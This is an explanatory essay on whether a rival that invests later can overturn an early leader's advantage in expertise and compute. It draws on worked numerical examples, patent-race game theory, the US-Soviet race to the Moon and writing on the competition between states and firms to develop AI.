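# Can a Rival Who Invests More Later Overcome an Early Lead in Expertise and Compute?

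## Leaders, rivals and what it means to win

In contests over a new technology, one competitor has often worked on it longer, understands it better and owns more of the equipment. A rival that is behind may have money, or be able to raise it, and decide to invest heavily later. That investment could overturn the early lead, come too late to matter, or only make both sides spend more. Economists have modelled races to complete research since the late 1970s, and researchers have more recently applied similar tools to companies and states developing artificial intelligence.

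The answer depends largely on timing, which the first models barely addressed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) traces these models to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), where each firm chose its investment once. Reinganum (1982) let a firm commit in advance to a schedule of spending. Neither approach covers a competitor that waits to see how the race is going and then invests more to catch up. Here, that competitor is called the rival, and the one ahead at the start is called the leader.

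### Expertise and compute

The leader's advantage can come from expertise and from compute. Expertise is how much progress a competitor gets from one unit of resources. Better methods, more experienced people and fewer failed experiments all increase it. Compute is the computing power a competitor can use, which in practice means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. The pace of progress is expertise multiplied by compute.

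A rival can buy compute directly, but expertise is harder to buy because much of it comes from having done the work. The rival can still gain some expertise through diffusion, which includes hiring people who have it, reading what the leader publishes, copying the leader's products and stealing its designs. Compute also has a build time, the delay between the decision to invest and the day the machines work, and the leader keeps advancing during that delay.

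An example with invented numbers shows how these quantities interact. The target is 1,000 units of progress, and the leader already has 300. The leader owns 50 units of compute and gets 2 units of progress a month from each, for a total of 100 a month. The rival starts with no progress. It also owns 50 units of compute but gets only 1 unit of progress a month from each, for a total of 50. The rival can order more compute at any time, which arrives four months later.

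| Month | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 4 | 700 | 200 | 500 |
| 7 | 1,000 (finished) | 350 | 650 |
| 20 | finished in month 7 | 1,000 (finished) | none |

If nobody invests, the leader covers its remaining 700 units in seven months, and the rival needs twenty months for its 1,000. Both own the same amount of compute, so the difference in pace comes entirely from expertise. New machines take four months to arrive, so the rival can use them for three months before the leader finishes if it orders on the first day, but not at all if it waits until month 3.

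The example favors the rival by assuming that twice the compute gives twice the pace. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of AI progress as research productivity times research compute raised to a power. Gan assumes a power of one half, which means a rival needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. That value hasn't been measured, but with any power below one, a rival has to buy more compute to catch up than the example suggests.

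A large advantage in compute also doesn't necessarily produce a large lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts the United States' AI computing infrastructure at roughly ten times China's, but finds no lasting gap in capability to match. It attributes this mainly to improvements in efficiency, which let a competitor do more with the machines it has, and to how easily AI technology spreads.

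### How far ahead

Being "six months ahead" can mean several things, and Gan distinguishes between them. The capability gap is the difference between the two competitors' capabilities today. The time lead, which Gan calls calendar lag, is how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. Catch-up time is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving.

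The example starts with a gap of 300 units. The time lead is three months, provided the leader gained its 300 units at its present pace. The catch-up time is six months, because the rival gains units at half that pace. By month 7 the gap has grown to 650 units, the time lead to six and a half months and the catch-up time to thirteen months.

Here all three grow together, but they don't have to. Gan considers a leader and a follower that both pause their capability research for two years while their stock of compute keeps growing. The gap between them stays the same. But if the follower secretly resumed work, it would need 12 months to close the gap at the start of the pause and only 5.74 months at the end, because it would have far more compute. A leader that tracked only the gap would wrongly think it was as safe as before.

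Diffusion makes the measures differ in the opposite direction. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81 percent from them, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate any actual country's position.

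### When a lead is decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead that its holder can turn into a lasting win before any rival can undo it. What counts as a win depends on the contest, and for a drug company it may be a patent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a much higher standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". He defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this definition for the goal of any race for advanced AI. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, the standard changes over time, so a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating others may also require being safe from their future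 attacks as well as being able to destroy them.

A lead meets this definition only if it is big enough. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, as Katja Grace (2014) summarises them in *Superintelligence 7*, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. Whether that is enough depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts slightly earlier can reach a very high level of capability while the next one is still far behind, but the same few months give little advantage if progress comes in modest steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability, where a competitor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

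In a guest passage in Grace's text, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers how much expertise a small group would need to outweigh a shortage of resources. He argues that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely.

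Even a very large lead matters only if the leader can use it. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure and still failed to get the governments it wanted. In the 1950s it also had a nuclear lead over the Soviet Union and did not strike Moscow. These cases suggest that strength does not easily turn into control. They are weaker evidence about a technology that would make control easy, as believers in a decisive AI lead expect AI to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, holds that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because if AI were improving itself very rapidly, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems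 from substantially superhuman ones. The two camps therefore disagree more about how fast AI will improve when it does its own research than about what a decisive advantage is.

A lead can also be decisive in economic terms. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) calls a lead decisive when the gaps keep widening over time, rather than when the leader reaches any single technological milestone. In its simulations, this happens once the feedback from being ahead is strong enough. In an essay with the same title, the report's author adds that a follower can close the capability gap through greater efficiency without closing the infrastructure gap. The follower's best system may then be as capable as the leader's, but the follower may still be able to run far fewer copies of it.

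### Races that end and contests that go on

The first runner to finish a marathon wins the prize permanently, and leading at the thirtieth kilometre earns nothing. Two bakeries on the same street compete indefinitely, with customers going to whichever is better that week. A bakery that falls behind in March can win customers back in June, though it never recovers the income it lost in between.

In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch call these definite and indefinite races. They count the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War as indefinite, since either side could always respond to the other's new ships by building more.

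Whether the contest has a finish line matters a great deal to a rival with money. If it has one, the rival can trail until near the end and still win by finishing first, but anything it spends after the leader has finished is wasted. If the contest is continuing, it is rarely too late to invest, but the leader collects the rewards of being ahead until the rival's investment works, and it can use them to respond.

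Writers disagree about whether the AI race has an endpoint. Prasad and Welch see no clear one and conclude that the United States must always stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a race needs a clearly defined goal ("there is no GDP race") and that a decisive strategic advantage is the only plausible candidate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches the best humans in every kind of thinking) to the expectation that the first state to build it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation is enough to make states act as if there were a finish line, whether or not one exists.

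One of Gan's calculations shows why the definition of winning matters. The follower breaks an agreed pause on the first day, while the leader observes it for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen position after a year. But once in front, it has nobody left to learn from, and its research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the course first, in month 39.6. The follower has therefore gained nothing by cheating if only finishing first counts, but it has gained about two years in front if being ahead is useful in itself.

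### Choosing when the other side chooses too

Whether the rival should spend depends on how the leader will respond, and the leader's decision likewise depends on the rival. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. A competitor's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the other does. In an equilibrium, every competitor is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing course alone.

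Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate this with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each has a different favourite, but both would rather be together than at their favourite shop. Whichever shop one friend goes to, the other's best response is to go there too. There are therefore two equilibria, and the theory does not predict which one the friends will end up in.

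An equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than another outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing with four payoffs. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the best response whether the competitor holds back (4 beats 3) or races (2 beats 0). In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

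They then dispute the numbers, lowering the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of its dangers. Holding back is now as good as racing against a competitor that holds back, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside the mutual race. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, as the two writers stress. Still, the exercise shows that how much the winner gains can determine whether anyone has to race. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a variable for the winner's advantage that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. In their model, a smaller advantage leaves both sides more room to pause.

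A competitor can also try to change its rival's best response. To do this, it needs to make a commitment, meaning a move that it cannot take back and that the rival can see. Announcing a huge data centre commits a leader to little, because it can still cancel. Once the leader has publicly signed and paid for the data centre, it has changed the situation the rival faces. Doing the same in secret would not influence the rival, because the rival would not know about it.

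Speed also matters, because a response to the other side's move can change the result only within a limited time, called the response window. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines AI firms that have agreed to slow down and finds that the longer a firm takes to respond, the larger the lead another can build and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

### Three outcomes

The example with the 1,000 units can end in three ways. In one, the leader wins because the rival orders no compute, or orders too little or too late to reach 1,000 first. In another, the rival overturns the lead by ordering enough compute, early enough, to reach 1,000 before the leader does.

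In an arms race, each side's investment makes the other invest more, with little or no lasting change in who is ahead. Suppose the rival orders enough compute on the first day to double what it has, and the leader, which faces the same four-month wait, does the same. From month 4 the leader adds 200 units a month and the rival 100. The leader now finishes in the middle of month 6 instead of at the end of month 7, six weeks earlier. The rival has gained no ground, because it has 350 units when the leader finishes, the same as if neither had ordered anything. Each side has paid for another 50 units of compute.

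## How much a rival who starts late has to spend

When both competitors ordered more compute, neither gained ground. To isolate the effect of the rival's spending, we can assume that the leader keeps to its original plan while the rival orders more, and ask how much compute the rival needs to finish first. This amount is a minimum, because the rival would need more if the leader also increased its spending.

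### The break-even amount

Let N be the progress needed to win and T the month in which the leader finishes. The rival owns b units of compute and gets e units of progress a month from each, so e measures its expertise. New compute takes D months to arrive. During those months the rival works with what it has and makes e·b·D units of progress. It then has T − D months for the rest. If it runs c units of compute in that time, it makes e·c·(T − D) units of progress, and it wins if this is more than what remains. That gives the condition

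c > (N − e·b·D) / (e·(T − D))

where c includes the compute the rival already had.

In the example, N is 1,000, e is 1, b is 50, D is 4 and T is 7. The rival has 200 units of progress when its order arrives and needs 800 more in the remaining three months. It therefore has to run more than about 267 units of compute, over five times the leader's 50. Since it already owns 50, it has to order about 217.

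Doubling the rival's expertise cuts this figure by more than half, because the machines it already owns also do more while it waits for new ones. With the leader's expertise, 2 units of progress a month instead of 1, the rival would have 400 units of progress by month 4 and would need only 100 units of compute to cover the other 600 in time. But it would still need twice the leader's compute to make up for the leader's head start of 300 and the four months it waits for its order.

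### When no amount is enough

The figure of 267 assumes that the rival orders its machines on the first day. If it orders later, they arrive later and have less time to run.

| Rival orders in month | Compute arrives in month | Compute needed to finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 267 |
| 1 | 5 | 375 |
| 2 | 6 | 700 |
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 1,350 |
| 3 | 7 | no amount is enough |

The first month of delay adds 108 units to what the rival needs, and the second adds another 325. As the arrival date approaches month 7, the time left approaches zero and the requirement grows without limit. If the rival orders in month 3 or later, no budget is large enough. A longer build time has the same effect as a late decision. If machines took six months to arrive instead of four, a rival that ordered on the first day would need 700 units, the same as one that waited two months with the four-month build time.

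The total amount of work does not rise in this way. A rival that orders on the first day runs 267 units for three months, or 800 unit-months of computing. One that orders in month 2 runs 700 units for one month, which is slightly less in total because its old machines have done more of the job. If the rival could rent compute by the month at a fixed price, starting late would not raise its bill, though it would still have to find somebody with several hundred idle units. A rival that has to buy machines pays full price for each one, however briefly it uses them before the race ends.

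### When more compute brings less and less

These figures are much higher if pace grows only with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes. A rival that orders on the first day needs 5.33 times its present pace to finish first. That takes 5.33 squared, or about 28, times its present compute, which is roughly 1,420 units instead of 267. If it orders in month 2, it needs 14 times its present pace and so 196 times its present compute, or 9,800 units.

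Renting also no longer protects a late rival from higher spending, because making the same progress in less time now takes more computing in total as well as at the peak. The rival that orders on the first day uses about 4,300 unit-months of computing, and the one that orders in month 2 uses 9,800.

Returns diminish partly because some steps have to wait for others. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next cannot run both at once, however many machines are free. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computing in 1967. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) quotes his conclusion that the sequential overhead alone would "place an upper limit on throughput".

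If a share s of the work has to be done in sequence and the rest can be spread over n times as many machines, the work goes 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast, which never exceeds 1/s however large n becomes. With a tenth of the work in sequence, the rival can reach the 5.33-fold pace it needs with a little over ten times its present compute. With a fifth in sequence, it can never go more than five times as fast, so it loses even if it has unlimited money and orders the machines on the first day. Sequential work, like build time, can therefore make the race unwinnable for a rich rival.

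### The advantage of buying later

Delay helps the rival in one way, because the same money buys better machines later. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out how much this is worth to someone with a fixed budget and one large calculation to run, who must choose between buying a computer now and waiting for a faster one. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's law.

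Let J be the number of months the job would take on a machine bought today. After a wait of s months, the same money buys a machine that is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job finishes after

s + J / 2^(s/18) months.

Waiting longer increases the first term, the delay, and shrinks the second, the time spent computing. Each month of waiting cuts the computing time by a fraction (ln 2)/18, or about 3.9 percent. This saves more time than it adds as long as the computing would still take more than 18/(ln 2) months, or about 26. A job shorter than that finishes soonest if it starts at once. A longer job, one that would take J months on current machines, finishes soonest if it starts after 26 × ln(J/26) months, when new machines will have cut the computing time to 26 months.

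The astronomers give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today. A buyer who waits a year finishes 26 months after the purchase, 3.25 months sooner than by starting immediately. The gain increases with the size of the job. By the same formula, the best wait for a 60-month job is almost 22 months, and the job is finished in month 48. If two competitors had equal budgets for that job, the one that waited would finish a year before one that bought a computer on the first day and used it throughout.

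*Computational Asteroseismology* describes how quickly an early purchase can lose its value. Its author built a specialised parallel computer to study the interiors of stars. About three years after the project settled on a design, processor speeds had quadrupled, and a smaller, less expensive machine with only 16 processors could match the original.

Cheaper machines help little in a short race like the one in the example. A rival that waits two months before ordering gets about 8 percent more computing power for its money but needs 2.6 times as much computing power. Diminishing returns also weaken the case for waiting. If pace grows with the square root of compute, the pace a fixed budget can buy doubles only every 36 months, and the threshold rises from 26 months to 52.

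The threshold also depends on Moore's law continuing at the same rate. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation, warns that the law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) predicts that growth will stay high for perhaps another 20 years but slow gradually. With a doubling time of 24 months, only jobs longer than about 35 months would be worth postponing.

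More seriously, the calculation leaves out learning by doing, which would speed up the rest of the early starter's work. In the 41.2-month example, waiting saves only 3.25 months, so an early starter whose experience raised its average pace by about 9 percent would finish at the same time as the one who waited. An improvement of that size over three years seems easy to achieve in research, where much of the expertise comes from the work itself. The advantage of waiting is harder to overcome on very long jobs, such as the 60-month one, where the early starter would have to become about 26 percent faster on average.

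The calculation also assumes that anyone can buy a machine immediately at the trend price. When many buyers compete for the same chips, the price may stop falling and deliveries may take longer. A rival that planned to buy late and cheaply could then face a longer build time.

### A more distant finish line

If the rival has any say over the goal of the race, it has another way to reduce what it needs. Suppose the leader in the example still adds 100 units of progress a month, but the target is above or below 1,000 units. As before, the rival orders on the first day, and pace is proportional to compute.

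| Target | Leader finishes in month | Compute the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 4 | no amount is enough |
| 800 | 5 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 267 |
| 2,000 | 17 | 138 |
| 5,000 | 47 | 112 |

The leader's head start and the rival's four-month wait are fixed, so they matter less when the target is more distant. But the rival's lower expertise means it gets half as much progress from each unit of compute, so however distant the target is, it needs more than 100 units, twice what the leader has.

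The rival has to spend more in total to reach a more distant target. To win the race to 2,000, it has to run 138 units for 13 months, or 1,800 unit-months, compared with 800 in the race to 1,000. However, it can spread that spending over time, which suits a competitor that is behind but can outspend the leader for years.

### The race to the Moon

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in space. Erickson (2018), in *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race*, lists the Soviet achievements up to then. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 and sent a dog into orbit a month later. Its Luna 2 became the first probe to reach the Moon in September 1959, and Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit on 12 April 1961. The first American attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957, ended in flames on the launch pad.

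Eight days after Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to review the options. In *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked if there was any space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". He named four candidates, including a laboratory in orbit and a Moon landing with a safe return.

The most detailed answer came from Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer who ran NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), he compared what each side's rockets could lift and estimated who could reach each goal first.

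| Goal | Soviet Union | United States | American chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed laboratory in orbit | 1961 | 1964 | not good |
| Radio transmitter landed softly on the Moon | at any time | early 1962 | "sporting" |
| Crew sent around the Moon | 1962 or 1963, with one man and fewer safety features | 1965 or 1966, with three men | "sporting" |
| Crew landed on the Moon and brought back | no date given | 1967 or 1968, with a crash programme | "excellent" |

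The laboratory corresponds to the bottom row of the table of ordering dates. The Soviet Union could launch a laboratory in 1961, but the American rocket for one would not be ready until 1964. On those dates, the United States could win only if the Soviet Union chose not to try. The landing, however, required a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one. The United States had no such rocket, and von Braun thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union did. Both sides would have to build one, so the Soviet Union's existing rockets gave it much less of an advantage in this race than in the others. SpaceNews reports the same reasoning from NASA's history website, which describes the Soviet head start as nullified.

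Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961. In the speech, which NASA reproduces, he conceded that large rocket engines gave the Soviet Union "many months of lead-time" and predicted further Soviet successes. For almost four years after the United States committed itself to the Moon, the Soviet Union kept reaching smaller milestones first. *The Other Competitor in the Race* lists the first woman in space in 1963, the first three-man crew in 1964 and the first spacewalk in March 1965.

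Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy that the United States had greater resources than the Soviet Union but had failed to marshal them. He put the extra cost at an average of about $1 billion a year for ten years. Another reply to Kennedy's review, described in American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, estimated that a Moon landing would cost about $33 billion, $10 billion more than NASA's entire projected budget for the decade.

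Johnson and von Braun also saw limits to what more spending could achieve. Johnson argued that the country could not skip the intermediate achievements, because they provided knowledge and experience it would need later and the Soviet Union would not share its own. Von Braun thought a second shift of workers would help in the most critical areas. He advised against a third because experience in industry showed that research and development went best with two shifts and moderate overtime, so adding workers had diminishing returns. His main proposal was to pick a few goals, "the fewer the better", and give the rest of the space programme lower priority.

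Dreier (2026) writes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that the United States "funded Apollo like a race it had to win". The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts spending on the landing programme at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $28 billion with the related Gemini flights and robotic probes, out of $49.4 billion for NASA as a whole. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The rockets and spacecraft took so long to build that a surge of money in 1968 would have come too late to replace the earlier spending.

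The Soviet Union had spent an estimated $6 billion to $10 billion on space up to 1964, compared with about $16 billion for the United States, according to a CIA paper from August of that year in The Black Vault's *Comparison of US and Estimated Soviet Expenditures For Space Programs*. According to Erickson, the Soviet Union devoted roughly twice as large a share of its national income to space but still spent far less in absolute terms. Two American astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, a year or two later than von Braun had hoped but within Kennedy's deadline.

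The Soviet Union had the early lead but did not enter the race to the Moon for three years, so this is a less clear case of later money overturning an early lead than it looks. Siddiqi's *A secret uncovered* (2004) uses a declassified decree to show that the Soviet government committed itself to a landing only on 3 August 1964. Until about 1963, its leading rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, and the officials in charge of the industry had not recognised how serious the Americans were. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also cooled on the idea in 1963 when Korolev told him it would cost the equivalent of $40 billion, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon*. Siddiqi puts actual spending on the Soviet landing project up to 1973 at 2.4 billion roubles, very roughly $7.2 billion, which is less than a third of what Apollo cost.

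Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* considers the Soviet Union's late start a real handicap but not the most important one. Soviet design bureaus fought each other and ran competing projects, and the military took much of the money for missiles. Short of funds and time, the engineers never tested the first stage of their Moon rocket, the N-1, on the ground before flying it. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed. If the programme had started 38 months earlier, at the time of Kennedy's 1961 speech, and every launch had moved forward by the same amount, the fourth failure would have come in September 1969, with still no landing. This is a crude check, because an earlier start might have left time for ground tests, but it suggests that the American victory did not depend entirely on the Soviet delay.

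Erickson gives most of the credit to management. NASA and its contractors had methods for coordinating thousands of suppliers and controlling design changes, and the Soviet system could not adopt them. In the formula's terms, the United States had both a higher e for this task and a larger c, even though it was behind in rockets. The Moon race is therefore good evidence for choosing a distant finish line, but it can't reliably show how much extra money makes up for a lack of expertise.

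A competitor that chooses a new goal for the race also needs others to accept it. Johnson pointed out that the United States was already ahead in communications and weather satellites, but a win there would have been less dramatic than sending people to the Moon. The Soviet Union faced the same difficulty in 1969, when it tried to bring back lunar soil with a robot before Apollo 11 could land. One attempt failed in June, and a second probe, Luna 15, crashed on the Moon while the American astronauts were there. Nikolai Kamanin, the general who oversaw cosmonaut training, had already written in his diary that only a crewed landing, not an automated machine, would be an adequate response to the American flights.

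## When a lead makes the rival give up

The figure of 267 units of compute is for a leader that does nothing while the rival catches up. If the leader instead doubles its own compute on the same day by buying 50 more units, it finishes six weeks earlier, and the rival needs 533 units to beat it, twice as many as before. A rival that foresees this may decide not to order anything.

Economists study the decision to give up in patent races, where firms work towards the same invention and the first to finish takes most or all of the reward. Each firm chooses its effort knowing that its rivals are doing the same, and any firm can drop out.

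### Why a tiny lead can be enough

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that under some conditions almost any lead ends the race. They called this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

In the simplest model, two equally skilled firms each pay a fixed amount per month for as long as they do research, and a firm that stops cannot return. A firm's chance of making the discovery depends only on its experience, meaning how long it has been at work. One firm starts slightly earlier. Neither can speed up, so the follower always has less experience, but it could still win because discovery is partly luck. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both firms stayed until the end, both would expect losses.

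An invented example shows why the follower gives up. The prize is worth 100 and research costs 6 a month. Each month of experience adds one percentage point to a firm's monthly chance of discovery, so the chance is 10 percent after ten months. A firm working alone takes 12.5 months on average to make the discovery, spending 75 for a profit of 25. If two firms start together and neither stops, the race lasts 8.9 months on average. Each firm spends 53 for an even chance of winning 100, an average loss of about 3.

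If one firm has a one-week head start and both stay to the end, both still expect a loss, of about 1.3 for the leader and 3.5 for the follower. But their prospects improve as they gain experience. About a week after the follower enters, the leader can expect to break even from then on, even against a rival that never stops. The follower needs almost three weeks to reach the same position. Between those two points, the leader is certain to stay and the follower would still expect a loss from staying, so the follower would leave.

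Both firms can work this out in advance. The leader knows it only has to get through one bad week, so it won't quit during that week. The follower knows this too, so it has no reason to start. Reasoning this way, from the end of a game back to its beginning, is called backward induction.

The follower gives up even though it would have a 49 percent chance of winning if both firms stayed in the race. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, a good chance of winning by luck won't keep a follower in the race unless it also has some hope of becoming the favourite.

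The result depends on the prize being too small for two firms to compete for it profitably. If the prize were 120 instead of 100, two firms that started together would each expect to gain about 7, and a week's head start would not drive the follower out. The result also depends on neither firm being able to commit in advance to staying in. A follower that could commit to continuing whatever happened could make the leader quit instead.

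### Races with a step in between

A follower has more reason to compete if one success can put it ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues add this possibility by dividing the race into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, which the other firm can observe, before it can work on the patentable design. A less experienced firm may leapfrog its rival by getting lucky and finishing the first stage sooner.

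Suppose the prize is still 100 and research still costs 6 a month. In the second stage, each firm has a 10 percent chance of finishing in any month. A firm alone in that stage spends 60 on average and gains 40. If both firms reach it, the race lasts half as long and each spends 30 for an even chance of winning 100, so each gains 20 on average. In the first stage, experience gives the leader a 25 percent chance of finishing each month, compared with 20 percent for the follower.

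If the leader finishes the first stage before the follower, the follower would have to spend 30 on average to catch up. Catching up is worth only 20, so the follower quits. If the follower finishes first, the leader would have to spend 24 for the same 20, so the leader quits.

The follower has a 44 percent chance of finishing the first stage before the leader, which would leave it alone in the race, a position worth 40. Competing until one of them finishes that stage costs the follower about 13, so it expects to gain about 4. In the one-stage race, a 49 percent chance of winning was not enough to make competing worthwhile. A lower chance is enough here because finishing the first stage first makes the other firm leave.

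With other values, the follower may still quit at the start. In the general version of the model, the follower may also compete until a certain date and then leave, or continue to the end unless the leader finishes the first stage early enough.

A follower may also be able to choose a method that makes leapfrogging more likely. *Two Ways to the Top* models firms that can use either a standard method or a "crazy" one. The standard method usually works, but it costs the follower more the further behind it is. The crazy method succeeds less often, but its cost doesn't depend on the gap. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method rather than giving up, and one success puts it ahead.

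### When the leader cannot see the rival's work

A rival can overtake a leader even without luck. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a race that involves no chance, in which the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins. In each period, a firm can take zero, one or two steps. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm without competition would always take one. Each firm sees how many steps the other took only after the period ends.

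When the finish is fairly close, the best choices are as follows.

| Follower's position | Leader takes | Follower takes |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the leader | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| 1 step behind | 1 or 2 steps, at random | 0 or 2 steps, at random |
| 2 or more steps behind | 1 step | 0 steps (drops out) |

The firms randomize because being predictable would put either at a disadvantage. Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If the leader were sure to take one step, the follower would take two, tie and share the prize, gaining 10 at a cost of 3. If the leader were sure to take two, the follower would drop out, and the leader would have paid for an unnecessary step.

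In equilibrium, the leader takes the single step 30 percent of the time. This gives the follower a 30 percent chance of gaining 10, which exactly covers its cost of 3. The follower drops out 80 percent of the time and takes two steps otherwise, so the leader expects to gain 17 whichever it chooses.

A follower two steps behind cannot catch up in one period, even if the leader is slow. It can only narrow the gap to one step, where its expected profit is zero, so it has nothing to gain by paying to try.

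The lead needed to make the follower give up therefore depends on how long the leader takes to see what the follower is doing. If that delay is half as long and firms can do half as much during it, half the lead is enough. As the delay approaches zero, so does the lead required, which is ε-preemption again. The economists add that a follower can still expect a profit if discovery is uncertain enough and the delay is long enough.

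The same mechanism affects the race to 1,000 units. The rival again orders on the first day, and the leader doubles its compute as soon as it learns of the order.

| Leader finds out after | Leader's new compute arrives in month | Leader finishes in month | Compute the rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 | 5.5 | 533 |
| 1 month | 5 | 6 | 400 |
| 2 months | 6 | 6.5 | 320 |
| 3 months | 7 | 7 | 267 |

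Keeping the order secret for three months halves what the rival needs. By then, the leader's response would come too late to help, so the leader would gain nothing by responding.

### Who works harder

In these models, firms can choose from only a few levels of effort. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, let firms choose any level in a race with two equally difficult stages. Each firm learns immediately when the other completes a stage.

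They found that a leader always works harder than a follower that is one stage behind. The leader's next success wins the whole prize, while the follower's only brings it level, which is worth less than half the prize. If the follower catches up, both firms increase their effort, because the former leader now has more to lose and the former follower has more to gain.

The follower drops out when being level with the leader is worth less than the lowest average cost of achieving a success, which is the comparison between 20 and 30 in the two-stage example. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, which covered a wide range of values, followers were most likely to quit when the fixed cost of staying in the race was high or the prize was small. Those that stayed usually spent less after falling behind, and none spent more.

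The economist Eric Rasmusen calls this the "Avis question", after the car rental company that advertised itself as trying harder because it was only number two. In his model too, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are even.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, found conditions under which the follower spends more than the leader. In his model, a firm's chance of making the discovery is the sum of a part that comes from its current effort and a part that comes from its accumulated knowledge, so the knowledge helps even if the firm is doing nothing new. One of his examples is a laboratory that grows bacterial cultures, where experiments already under way may succeed without further work. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can therefore cut its spending, and the follower outspends it.

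Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of settings, excluding a few percent because of numerical problems. In half of the combinations, each additional unit of knowledge raised the chance of discovery by the same amount, and the follower always outspent the leader. In the other half, each additional unit raised the chance by more than the last. The follower outspent the leader in every position in only 13 percent of those cases, because a follower with little knowledge often held back its spending at first.

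The follower was still more likely to lose when it spent more than the leader. In one simulation, the leader started with one and a half times the stock of knowledge that firms reach in the long run, and the follower started with none. The follower spent more throughout and narrowed the gap, but it won only 28 percent of the time. The leader was willing to cut back because it lost little of its advantage by doing so.

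The models differ in their conclusions partly because they assume different kinds of costs. In Doraszelski's model, the first units of effort cost almost nothing, so a firm always has some reason to continue. In Grossman and Shapiro's model and the simplest model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm pays a fixed cost to stay in the race, so quitting can be the better choice. A data centre or a large research team is closer to a fixed cost.

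They also differ in how knowledge works. In Doraszelski's model, knowledge adds to current effort, so a firm can use it in place of some spending. He notes that if knowledge worked only in combination with current effort, the leader could have a stronger incentive to spend, and the result would shift towards the leader pulling further ahead. The example with the 1,000 units fits this second case, because expertise multiplies compute and each machine is worth twice as much to the leader as to the rival.

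The loser's reward also matters. In Doraszelski's main examples, the loser gets a fifth of the winner's prize. If the loser can copy the invention immediately at no cost and earn as much as the winner, each firm prefers to wait for the other to invent it.

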